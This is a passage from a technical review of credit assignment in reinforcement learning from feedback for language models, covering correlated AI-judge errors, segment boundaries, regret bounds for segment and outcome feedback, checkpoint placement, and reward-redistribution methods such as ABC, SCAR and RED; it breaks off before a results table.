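The argument about a fixed budget also depends on errors being independent, but AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39 and provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones.

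*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same Qwen3 model, so even an unlimited number of these votes would be worth less than 1.1 independent ones. These correlations are between judgements of the same item, so they are not estimates of $\rho$ for the tokens of one response. However, they show that 300 judgements from one model may reduce noise far less than the formula for a fixed budget suggests.

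The noise can also differ from token to token. *Se-DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO that learns how much credit each token should get, models each token's reward as its true value plus an error whose variance depends on the token. If the errors are independent and every token in a segment is given the segment's mean reward, the segment's total noise is the average of its tokens' variances. With nine tokens of variance 1 and a neighbour of variance 100, putting the nine in one segment and the neighbour in another gives a total noise of 101, while putting all ten in one segment gives 10.9. Merging is therefore most useful around unreliable tokens, provided their neighbours' true rewards are similar.

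### Why the position of the boundaries matters

Equal segments suit a reward that changes at a steady rate. In the seasons answer the quality changes abruptly, because the fourth sentence is false and the others are true. Let each token in a true sentence have a true reward of 0.5 and each token in the false sentence −0.5. With independent errors and $c^2 = 1$, different ways of dividing the 90 tokens give these results:

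| Division | Segments | Averaging error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Three equal parts | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Before, during and after the false sentence | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Five equal parts | 5 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Sentences | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Single tokens | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Splitting the answer into five equal parts is worse than splitting it into three, and no better than leaving it whole, because two of the five parts mix true and false text. Moving the boundaries of the three parts to the edges of the false sentence cuts the total error from 10.5 to 3 without adding noise.

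Statisticians study this problem under the name change-point detection. *Consistencies and rates of convergence of jump-penalized least squares estimators* (Boysen, Kempe and colleagues, 2009) analyses methods that minimise the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each boundary. With $n$ observations, the typical error falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ if the signal is constant between a limited number of jumps, and roughly as $n^{-1/3}$ if it changes gradually. A hundred times as many observations of the same signal would thus reduce the error about tenfold with jumps but less than fivefold with gradual change.

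Li and colleagues' formula contains the true rewards, which no developer can observe. Substituting the noisy rewards is not enough because, as Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024) explain in *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, the fit to the observed data keeps improving as boundaries are added and becomes perfect when every point is its own segment. A useless boundary chosen in advance improves the observed fit by $c^2$ on average while increasing the true error by $c^2$. To correct for this, a developer has to add a penalty of $2c^2$ per segment instead of $c^2$.

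If the developer looks for boundaries in the noisy rewards, the penalty per boundary must be higher still, because a search over many positions will find some that look good by luck. The Schwarz criterion, one standard rule, sets the penalty at $2c^2\ln N$ when the noise variance is known, which is $11.4c^2$ for 300 tokens.

This makes a single false sentence hard to find. In the seasons answer with $c^2 = 1$, putting boundaries on both sides of the false sentence improves the observed fit by 14.5 on average, but the criterion adds a penalty of 18, so a search could easily leave the answer undivided. Sentence boundaries are known in advance, so they incur only the lower penalty of 2 per segment, and dividing the answer into sentences then scores better on average than leaving it whole. Punctuation can therefore be a better guide to where to divide the answer than noisy token rewards, even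 though it adds some unnecessary boundaries.

Li and colleagues search the token rewards for "pivot tokens", whose reward differs sharply from that of the token before, and start a new segment at each one. Noise alone can create such differences. If token errors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the errors of two neighbours differ by more than 2 about 16% of the time, so a cutoff of 2 would produce about 47 false boundaries in 300 tokens. To avoid overly fine segments, Li and colleagues treat tokens whose rewards are close to the threshold between good and bad as neutral.

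Other methods place boundaries without using token rewards. *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the response into segments that each contain about the same number of tokens where the model is uncertain what to write next. Each segment's credit depends partly on how much it raises the model's probability of the correct final answer. Models trained with these boundaries performed better than models trained with fixed-length segments. But uncertainty is only a proxy for a change in quality. A model that has learned the common misconception about the seasons may confidently write "closest", in which case no uncertain token would mark the start of the error.

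### Why a smaller reward error may not improve learning

Squared error measures how far a reward is from its true value, but the policy learns from differences between rewards. Suppose the word "farthest" has a true reward of 1 and "closest" a true reward of 0. A reward model that gives both words 0.5 has a total squared error of 0.5, and the policy learns nothing from it. A model that gives them 2 and −1 has four times the error, yet it moves the policy in the right direction.

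*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for scores of whole answers. A policy can learn very slowly even from a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if the model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. The paper's lower bound on training time doubles when the variance of those scores falls to one eighth. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, some policies improved more with an imperfect reward model than with the true reward, because the imperfect model's scores for their answers were further apart.

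The effect of a reward error also depends on which answer is misscored. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong reward makes little difference if the policy almost never writes the answer. The paper also proves that a mediocre answer can delay training if the policy writes it more often than the best one, so scoring it too low can speed up learning. The proofs use a simplified policy and a single prompt, but the experiments also showed that partial credit can do harm when a model produces partly correct outputs much more often than fully correct ones.

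This matters for fine-grained rewards, which often give partial credit. With sentence rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the flawed seasons answer earns 2 out of 3 points. If a model usually writes worse answers, sometimes this one, and rarely a fully correct one, it may learn to favor the flawed answer. A response-level reward that gives 0 to any answer with a false sentence avoids this. But Shang and colleagues study one score for a complete output, and a separate penalty on the false sentence might counteract the effect.

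Even perfectly accurate token rewards can produce the wrong update if the algorithm ignores a token's effect on later rewards. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses a method in which a model learns from token-level feedback on its own text. If each token gets credit only for its own reward, the update is generally biased relative to the objective for the whole sequence. In the seasons answer, a reward model could reasonably put the whole penalty on "July", the word that completes the false claim. The policy would then become less likely to write "July" after "closest", but it would get no signal to avoid "closest". Passing later rewards back to earlier tokens removes this bias but makes the gradient noisier.

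## How much data each level of feedback requires

The error formula gives the accuracy of a given set of rewards, but not the number of episodes a learner needs before it acts well. Several theorems about that number seem to conflict. In some, finer feedback saves an exponential amount of data, while in others it saves almost none. Most of the conflict comes from different assumptions about the feedback and the data already collected.

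*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analysed tasks small enough to list every state and action in a table. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the results to large tasks in which each reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Both papers divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments. Every step has a true reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, but the learner receives feedback only once per segment. Its regret is the total reward it loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy.

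### Thumbs up or thumbs down

With binary feedback, a rater approves a segment with probability $\sigma(R)$, where $R$ is the segment's total reward. The Bradley-Terry model applies the same sigmoid to the difference between two segments' total rewards.

The sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat at both ends, which makes long segments hard to learn from. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and $r_{\max} = 0.5$. A perfect episode totals 10, and one with a single zero-reward action totals 9.5. If the rater judges the whole episode, the perfect one gets a thumbs-down about once in 22,000 ratings and the flawed one about once in 13,000, so a learner would need a very large number of ratings to detect the difference. If the rater judges two steps at a time, the flawed segment totals 0.5 instead of 1 and gets a thumbs-up 62% of the time instead of 73%.

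Liu and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a task on which regret is at least of the order

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right) d\,\sqrt{Km}$$

provided that $r_{\max}$ is at least 0.5 and there are enough episodes. Du and colleagues had proved a similar bound for small tasks, with a slightly smaller exponent. The upper bounds for the algorithms in both papers contain the same exponential, multiplied by other terms that also depend on $m$.

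The part of the lower bound that changes with the number of segments is $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)\sqrt{m}$. For the 20-step example, it takes these values:

| Segments | Steps per segment | Factor for a fixed number of episodes | Factor for a fixed number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 148 | 148 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 5.7 | 25.7 |

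Most of the gain comes from the first few cuts. After that, the square root dominates, because ratings of short segments are about as random as ratings of longer ones, but the differences to detect are smaller. Suppose one policy is slightly better than another at every step. Halving a segment halves the difference in total reward, so in the steep part of the curve each rating carries about a quarter as much information. With twice as many ratings, each episode provides about half as much information as before.

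The last column is our own adjustment for the number of ratings each episode needs. An episode with ten segments needs ten ratings, so a developer with a fixed number of ratings gets fewer episodes when the feedback is finer. The average regret per episode then varies with $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)\,m$, which is lowest at 5 segments. Without the adjustment, regret is lowest at 10.

These numbers describe a bound, not a measured optimum. The bound concerns the worst task for each $m$, and that task can change with $m$. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with 24 steps and $r_{\max} = 0.1$, regret fell substantially as the number of segments rose from 1 towards 24, although the factor for a fixed number of episodes would be lowest at 2. Their lower bound does not cover rewards that small. In simulations by Du and colleagues with 100 steps per episode and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, regret grew very rapidly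 as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. The simulations therefore support the exponential penalty for long segments better than they support the square root.

A developer can check for the flat part of the curve without knowing $r_{\max}$. If raters approve or reject nearly every segment, the ratings provide little information about which segments are better, and shorter segments may help.

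### Noisy sums

Suppose instead that the learner sees a number for each segment, equal to the sum of its step rewards plus noise. Both papers assume that each step adds its own independent error. Halving the segment length then halves both the difference to detect and the noise variance, so each number carries half as much information. There are twice as many numbers, so the total information stays the same.

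If the noise variance is 1 per step, a single score for a 20-step episode has an error variance of 20. If the episode is instead scored in ten two-step segments, each score has an error variance of 2, and their sum again has an error variance of 20. The learner has to find the policy with the highest total reward, and the ten scores measure an episode's total no more accurately than the single score does.

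Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on regret of order $d\sqrt{HK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and neither bound depends on the number of segments $m$. In simulations by Du and colleagues, regret stayed almost the same for small numbers of segments and fell slightly for large ones. When the learner must also learn how its actions change the state, the regret has additional terms, but the number of segments still matters little.

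The cancellation requires noise to shrink as segments get shorter. If a judge makes an error of the same size on every segment, however short, the sum of ten scores has ten times the error variance of one score, and finer feedback would be worse. Even when noise does shrink, whole-episode scores are better if every score costs the same, because the same budget covers more episodes. This fits Knox and colleagues' simulations, in which longer clips did better when the number of labels was held fixed.

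### Segments of unequal length

Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose the segment boundaries after seeing an episode but before receiving its binary ratings. Their bound depends on the square root of a sum over segments. A segment of $\ell$ steps adds roughly $e^{\ell r_{\max}}$ to the sum, so one long segment can outweigh all the others. In the 20-step example, the sum is about 57 for four segments of 5 steps and about 1,114 for three segments of 2 steps and one of 14. Its square root is 4.4 times as large for the unequal division.

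For a fixed number of segments, equal lengths give the smallest bound, and also gave the lowest regret in simulations with four and six segments. But the proof considers only segment lengths, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better method could benefit from placing boundaries according to content.

In the seasons answer, all tokens in a segment had to share one reward, so placing boundaries around the false sentence worked much better than spacing them equally. In the segment-feedback papers, the learner works out a separate reward for each kind of step from many overlapping totals. A segment that mixes different kinds of steps is still useful there because other segments contain the same steps in other combinations.

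### Recovering step rewards from exact totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether a learner with only outcome rewards can do as well as one with process rewards. The learner has a fixed set of $n$ trajectories and knows the total reward of each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It searches a list of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals:

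$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R_i\Big)^2$$

The learner can then train on $\hat r$ as though someone had supplied a reward for every step. If the true reward function is on the list and the totals contain no noise, the error in the estimated value of any policy $\pi$ is at most of the order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The coverage ratio $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any state-action pair more often than the policy that collected the data. Outcome supervision is therefore no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in $H$, as long as the data covers what the new policy will do. Those factors can still be large. At a fixed $C$, the bound requires eight times as many trajectories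 when their length doubles.

Shared states limit how far errors in the fitted rewards for single steps can cancel in the total. Suppose two different openings lead to the same state, and the fitted reward is 0.2 too high on one and 0.2 too low on the other. No error in the later steps can cancel both, so some of the totals are wrong and the mistake is detectable in the fit. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie use this argument to prove that coverage of individual states and actions is enough, without coverage of complete trajectories.

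The two kinds of coverage can differ greatly. In a task with 20 yes-or-no choices, the state might record only how many choices the learner has made. If the data comes from random choices, a policy that always chooses yes makes each choice twice as often as the data does, so $C$ is 2. The same policy produces its one complete trajectory about a million times as often as that trajectory appears in the data.

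For a language model that writes token by token, this advantage disappears. The state contains all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. As Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point out, state coverage then becomes trajectory coverage. If training makes every token of a 90-token answer 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 81 times as probable. For 1,000 tokens, the factor is about $10^{21}$. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee would require an impossible amount of data. The theorem is more informative for games and robots, where many routes lead to the same situation.

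### Rating one segment and comparing two

The results for thumbs-up ratings do not directly apply to the pairwise comparisons used in most preference-based training. A rating depends on a segment's total reward, so it needs a fixed standard in which a total of 0 means a 50% chance of approval. Comparisons don't need this standard because they depend only on the difference between two totals. The two episodes with totals of 10 and 9.5 both receive a thumbs-up more than 99.99% of the time, but a judge comparing them picks the better one 62% of the time.

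Comparisons between similar behaviours thus avoid the flat part of the sigmoid even when the behaviours are long, as with the two seasons answers, which differ in only one word. Comparisons fall on the flat part when one behaviour is far better than the other. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie extend their theorem to pairwise preferences between trajectories whose total rewards lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$, which multiplies the error bound by $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$. The exponential part is about 7 when $V_{\max}$ is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. Developers can reduce this effect in practice by choosing pairs that are close in quality, but judges also disagree most about the closest pairs.

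Comparisons also avoid errors from leniency. A rater who adds 0.1 to every step's reward raises the approval rate of every segment, and a learner that does not correct for this will overestimate all the rewards. The same leniency has no effect on a comparison between segments of equal length.

### How the signal from early steps fades

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks how many pass-or-fail final results it takes to tell whether step $t$ of a process, such as a production line or a chain of reasoning, went right or wrong. The two possibilities lead to different mixtures of states just after step $t$. The chi-squared divergence $\Delta^2$ measures how different these mixtures are, and telling them apart takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ samples.

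Later steps blur the difference. If each one preserves at most a share $\eta$ of the divergence, the final results contain at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$, and the number of results needed to tell the possibilities apart grows exponentially with the distance to the end. With $n$ results, a step can be judged only if it lies within the critical horizon, which is approximately

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

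With $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 10,000 results, the horizon is about 47 steps. With $\eta = 0.90$ it is about 72. Extra data helps little, since at $\eta = 0.85$ twice as many results extend the horizon by about 4 steps, and 100 times as many extend it by 28.

Suppose the work is either sound or faulty, and each step has the same small chance $p$ of repairing a fault or introducing one. Then $\eta = (1-2p)^2$, so a contraction of 0.85 means that the work switches between sound and faulty in about 4% of steps. The signal also fades when faults are permanent, because later steps can introduce new ones. If every step has a 5% chance of going wrong, an attempt that is still sound with 20 steps to go passes only 36% of the time, so a failure is weak evidence of where the first fault occurred.

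Sampling several continuations from the same point, like adding more judges, has limited value if their results are correlated. In Emadi's test on grade-school math problems, the correlation was about 0.49, and the continuations never provided more evidence than about 2.2 independent ones would.

The horizon is only an upper bound, so a step within it may still be impossible to judge. Emadi concludes that final tests suffice for a 50-stage process when $\eta = 0.90$, but the theorem implies only that they might. Experiments on the horizon itself used artificial chains with known contraction, and accuracy fell to chance at or before the predicted distance. Applying the formula to a language model requires an estimate of $\eta$ for its reasoning steps, and that value depends on which wordings one treats as the same state.

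### Where to place checkpoints

With checkpoints partway through a task, each step needs to influence only the result at the next checkpoint. The hardest step to judge is therefore the one at the start of the longest stretch without a checkpoint. If every step blurs the signal equally, even spacing makes that stretch as short as possible. In an artificial chain of 20 steps with three checkpoints, even spacing reduced the worst-case error by 40% to 47% compared with early, late or random placement.

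Emadi gives an example of a 50-stage semiconductor process with $\eta = 0.85$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, in which the final test costs $10 per wafer and each inspection $50. Leaving out a small correction for the error rate that the developer will accept, the formulas give these minimums:

| Checkpoints | Longest gap | Wafers needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 16,900 | $169,000 |
| 1 | 25 | 291 | $17,400 |
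| 4 | 10 | 25 | $5,300 |
| 9 | 5 | 11 | $5,200 |
| 49 | 1 | 6 | $14,500 |

A single checkpoint in the middle cuts the minimum cost by about 90%, but inspecting every stage costs almost three times as much as inspecting every fifth stage. Long processes still need many checkpoints, because the number of checkpoints must grow at least in proportion to $H/\log H$ to keep the number of samples polynomial in $H$.

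When some steps blur the signal more than others, Emadi measures distance by adding up $\ln(1/\eta_t)$ over the steps. The designer starts at the beginning and places each checkpoint as far along as the sample budget allows. In one example, a customer has 50 contacts with a company, the first 11 with $\eta = 0.6$ and the rest with 0.95. With 1,000 customers, one checkpoint after contact 16 is enough to meet the condition, because the 34 contacts after it blur the signal less in total than the 16 before it. For a language model, this rule would put checkpoints close together where the reasoning could branch in many directions and further apart where each step follows almost mechanically from the last.

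### Why the theorems reach different conclusions

| Feedback | Main assumption | Most that finer feedback can save | Errors allowed in the fine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down per segment | Approval follows a sigmoid of the total reward | Exponential in segment length | Random errors that follow the sigmoid |
| Noisy sum per segment | Every step adds independent noise | Almost nothing | Random errors with variance proportional to length |
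| Exact total per trajectory | The data covers the new policy's states and actions | A polynomial factor in the number of steps | None in the main theorem |
| Pass or fail at the end | Every step blurs the difference between good and bad states | Exponential in distance from the end | Random inspection errors |

Coverage explains much of the difference between Emadi's result and that of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie. Suppose the data comes from a policy that gets each step right 90% of the time, and the learner wants to evaluate one that never makes a mistake. Only 1 in 194 trajectories in the data is still in the state "everything correct so far" after 50 steps, and only about 1 in 38,000 after 100. The coverage ratio $C$ therefore grows exponentially with trajectory length, and so does the bound on how much data outcome supervision needs. For this reason, Emadi excludes deep processes in which any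 step may fail from the equivalence.

The theorems also address different questions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie bound the error in a policy's total value, while Emadi asks whether a particular step was right. If faults are often repaired, the signal can fade even when coverage is good, but an early step that leaves no trace in the results also has little effect on them. At the 47-step horizon in the example above, the state after the early step can change the pass rate by less than 1 percentage point. Misjudging that step matters little if the pass rate is already high. On a hard problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts, a change of half a percentage point would double the success rate or reduce it to zero, so the missing signal matters much more.

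The amount of data required also depends on the type of feedback. When the feedback is the sum of the step rewards, an early step's contribution is fully included in the total, and later steps only add noise. Detecting a difference of 0.5 in one step then takes roughly 80 totals for a 20-step episode and 200 for a 50-step episode, so the number needed grows in proportion to episode length. When the feedback is pass or fail, later steps can erase the early step's contribution. Total reward and pass rate can also differ widely. A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes all 100 steps of an episode correctly only 37% of the time.

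*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis on limits of language models, analyzes when supervision of reasoning helps. The analysis includes a separation of order $n/\log n$ that depends on a condition called chain non-redundancy. This gap grows almost in proportion to $n$, so it is far smaller than an exponential one. Emadi also cites independent work that proves an exponential gap between outcome feedback and step feedback for some specially constructed tasks.

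### What happens when the fine labels are wrong

The main theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie compares outcome supervision with perfect step rewards. Real step labels contain errors, so this comparison favours process supervision, and the result is if anything stronger for real labels. A separate theorem covers step rewards that are estimates of the advantage, for instance from sampled continuations. The loss in performance is then at most $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ plus the optimiser's error, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the estimates and $C$ again measures coverage. With 20 steps, $C = 4$ and a typical error of only 0.01 per step, the bound is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real losses will usually be smaller because errors partly cancel, but the bound guarantees little even when the labels are quite accurate.

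In Emadi's framework, an inspection that gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$ preserves a share $(1-2e)^2$ of the signal. An error rate of 10% leaves 64%, and 30% leaves 16%. In the 50-stage process, inspectors might be wrong 10% of the time when they check every fifth stage but 30% of the time when they check every stage, because small faults are harder to recognise. The minimum number of samples would then be about 18 with the coarser checks and 37 with the finer ones. With perfect inspectors, the finer checks needed fewer samples, so the loss of accuracy reverses the order.

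None of these theorems corrects an error that the judges share, such as the misconception about the seasons. The segment-feedback papers define the true reward by what raters approve on average, so the misconception becomes part of the target. Emadi's inspectors may have different rates of false alarms and missed faults, but their verdicts must depend on whether the work is sound. Extra checkpoints therefore cannot reveal a mistake that every inspector would approve.

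## Splitting one score among tokens

Labelling every sentence or token takes far more work than judging a whole answer. Reward redistribution avoids that work by dividing the reward model's single score for an answer among its parts. This adds no human judgement, so any error in the total carries over to the parts. If the reward model mistakenly gives the flawed seasons answer 0.9 instead of 0.2, token rewards that add up to 0.9 contain the same excess of 0.7. Only new labels or a better reward model would correct it.

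Redistribution can therefore help in only two ways. The reward model may contain information that its final score leaves out, such as which words the score depended on. Spreading rewards over the answer may also make them easier to learn from, even if it adds no information. Giving every token an equal share tests only the second possibility.

### Why the best policy stays the same

A policy that receives rewards along the way might learn to collect them at the expense of the final result. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of extra reward that avoids this, known as potential-based shaping. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and adds to each step

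$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the intermediate potentials cancel when the steps are summed. If finished answers have a potential of zero, the total reward changes only by $-\Phi$ of the prompt. This shift is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

A simpler argument works for redistribution. If the token rewards add up to the original score, every policy earns the same expected total as before. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on this equality. The argument holds even when a token's share depends on later text, whereas a potential can depend only on the text so far.

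The equality fails with discounting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at token 90 counts only 41% as much as the same reward at the first token, so dividing the score would favour answers whose rewards come early.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) also prove in *RED* that shaping leaves every advantage unchanged if the value function is exact, because the value of each state falls by $\Phi(s)$, which offsets the added reward. Shaping can still help in practice because learned value functions are imperfect, and a good potential leaves them less to learn.

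### Attention weights

Attention-based credit (ABC), from Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses numbers that the reward model already computes. Most reward models are transformers, which update their representation of each token by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens. These attention weights are never negative. The score depends on the representation of the last token, so ABC takes that token's weights in the last attention layer, averages them over the layer's parallel sets of weights, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. Token $t$, with weight $\alpha_t$, then receives

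$$r_t = \alpha_t\,R(x,y)$$

ABC can also leave part of the score at the last token. The method adds almost no computation, but the policy and the reward model must divide text into the same tokens.

ABC also assumes that attention measures contribution, which is doubtful. Cao and colleagues point out that much of a reward model's processing happens before the last layer. In their example, ABC gave a large share of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words.

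Another weakness is that all tokens in an answer receive rewards of the same sign. If the flawed seasons answer scores 0.8 and the reward model attends most to "closest", that word receives the largest reward. If the answer scores −0.8, the true sentences receive negative rewards too. The sign is also arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score does not change any preference. Adding 2 to all scores would change the −0.8 to 1.2 and make every negative reward in the answer positive.

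### Shapley values

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, can give positive and negative rewards within one answer. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the $n$ units of the answer, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. The payoff $v(S)$ of a set of units is the reward model's score for a text that contains only those units, with blank space in place of the others. Each unit receives the average change in score from adding it, over every order in which the units could be added:

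$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

SCAR sets the payoff of an empty text to zero, so the shares add up to the score of the complete answer.

Suppose a reward model takes off 1 point when "closest" and "July" both appear in the fourth sentence, and nothing when either is blank. Whichever word is filled in second triggers the penalty, so averaging over the two orders gives each word −0.5. An annotator could mark either word as the mistake, and the method splits the penalty between them. In a film review that called some scenes disturbing but ended in praise, SCAR gave −0.5 to "disturbing" and +4.0 to "moving".

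An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of units, which means 64 scores for six sentences and about $10^{27}$ for 90 tokens. SCAR therefore approximates the result with Owen values, which arrange the units in nested groups. The calculation tries different combinations within a unit's own group but includes or leaves out each other group as a whole, so the number of scores grows only with the square of the number of units.

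SCAR still takes considerable compute. On a summarisation task with a model of 1 billion parameters, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when the score was split among tokens and 7 when it was split among phrases. The two versions earned similar rewards, though Cao and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of the token-level version. SCAR also assumes that the reward model can sensibly score text with gaps, but training on human comparisons of complete answers does not teach it to do so. A program that only checks the final answer to a mathematics problem cannot score such text at all.

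### Gains over equal shares

Both papers compared their method with ordinary RLHF and with equal shares, using PPO for all of them. The figures below are average scores from the reward model, taken over the course of training for Chan and colleagues and on test prompts after training for Cao and colleagues. The scales differ between tasks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task and method | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | ABC or SCAR |
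|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ABC | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, ABC | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, ABC | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Film reviews, SCAR | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, SCAR | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue, SCAR | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

In dialogue, equal shares account for 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point lead over ordinary RLHF, so most of that gain came from easier optimisation. On summaries, the confidence intervals of all three methods overlap. The attention weights clearly helped only on film reviews, where ABC matched ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half the steps. When Chan and colleagues took the weights from the policy instead of the reward model, the reward was about the same as with ordinary RLHF, so the useful information on that task came from the reward model.

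Splitting the score equally among tokens helped in dialogue in one paper and hurt in the other, although both used the same kind of data and models of the same size. The papers measured performance differently, which may explain part of this. A policy that learns faster can have a higher average score over the course of training even if the final policy is no better.

Spreading the reward helped most with long answers. Chan and colleagues raised the required length of the film reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. Ordinary RLHF failed in more runs as the length grew, while ABC and equal shares remained stable. Training with ABC or SCAR can still collapse at a high learning rate.

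AI judges also preferred the resulting answers, but by less than the reward scores suggest. In dialogue, the judge preferred ABC's answers to those of ordinary RLHF 69% of the time, and SCAR's 56% of the time. On summaries, SCAR scored 2.75 points higher than ordinary RLHF, which corresponds to a 94% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred its summaries only 61% of the time. The reward model for that task agreed with about 74% of the human preferences in its validation data, so a policy that scores higher on it also learns more of the reward model's mistakes.

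### Differences between prefix scores

RED asks how the score changes as the answer grows. A prefix is the answer up to a given token, and each token receives the score of the prefix that includes it minus the score of the prefix that stops just before it:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

If the score is 0.6 just before "July" and −0.4 just after, "July" receives −1. When the rewards are added up, all the intermediate scores cancel:

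$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = R(x,y) - R(x,\varnothing)$$

The last term, the score of the prompt with no answer, is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it does not change the best policy. Unlike an ABC or SCAR share, a prefix score depends only on the text so far, so it can serve as a potential.

RED needs no extra training and very little extra computation. A standard reward model processes text from left to right and has an internal state at every token, so a single pass can score every prefix. But the method assumes that these prefix scores are meaningful. Ideally, each would predict the final score that the policy will reach from that point. The difference between the predictions before and after a token would then be exactly that token's advantage.

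Standard training does not ensure this, because the loss uses only the score at the end of a complete answer. The prefix "In January the northern half" may score badly just because it is unfinished, and the words that complete the sentence would then earn a reward for finishing it. Score differences performed poorly in the 2025 experiment with sentence-level rewards, which illustrates the risk.

### How errors in prefix scores cancel

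Let $e_t$ be the error in the prefix score after token $t$, and suppose that these errors are independent with variance $s^2$. The reward for token $t$ then has the error $e_t - e_{t-1}$, with variance $2s^2$. The next token's reward has the error $e_{t+1} - e_t$, which contains $e_t$ with the opposite sign. Adding up the rewards from token $t$ to the end leaves only

$$e_T - e_{t-1}$$

The variance of this sum is again $2s^2$, no matter how many tokens it covers. If 90 token rewards had independent errors, each with variance $2s^2$, their sum would have variance $180s^2$.

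PPO gives later surprises less weight when $\lambda$ is below 1, so the errors cancel only partly. Far from the end of a long answer, and before the critic has learned to correct for the errors, the error variance of the advantage is about $2s^2/(1+\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.95$ this is $1.03s^2$, compared with $20.5s^2$ for independent token errors of the same size. Most of this variance comes from $e_{t-1}$, the error in the score of the text before the token. This error is the same whichever token comes next, so it makes the updates noisier but does not favour one choice over another.

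These errors do not cancel in an algorithm that credits each token only with its own reward. Larger units help such an algorithm, because the true change is usually larger while the error variance stays at $2s^2$. Neighbouring prefixes probably also share much of their error, since they differ by a single token. If the correlation is 0.9, the error variance of one token's reward falls from $2s^2$ to $0.2s^2$. The error in the complete answer's score, $e_T$, does not cancel, and ordinary RLHF has the same error.

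Shapley values reduce noise by averaging instead. With six sentences, each sentence's share is a weighted average of 32 score differences. If every score except the fixed zero for an empty text has an independent error of variance $s^2$, the share has an error variance of only about $0.12s^2$. But text with gaps is less like a reward model's training data than an unfinished answer is, so $s^2$ is probably larger. Any tendency to score text lower because it has gaps would also affect many of the scores at once.

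Li, Li and colleagues tested RED with deliberately inaccurate token rewards. They added random noise to the reward of every token except the last, with the same standard deviation as the answer's own token rewards, then subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. The policy still earned more reward than with ordinary RLHF. This shows that training can tolerate a good deal of misplaced credit when the errors are random and the total stays fixed. The test does not cover errors in the reward model's overall score.

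### RED's results with different models

In the main experiments, Li, Li and colleagues compared PPO with and without RED on general questions (the Nectar dataset) and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 also compared each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning. The last two columns give the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

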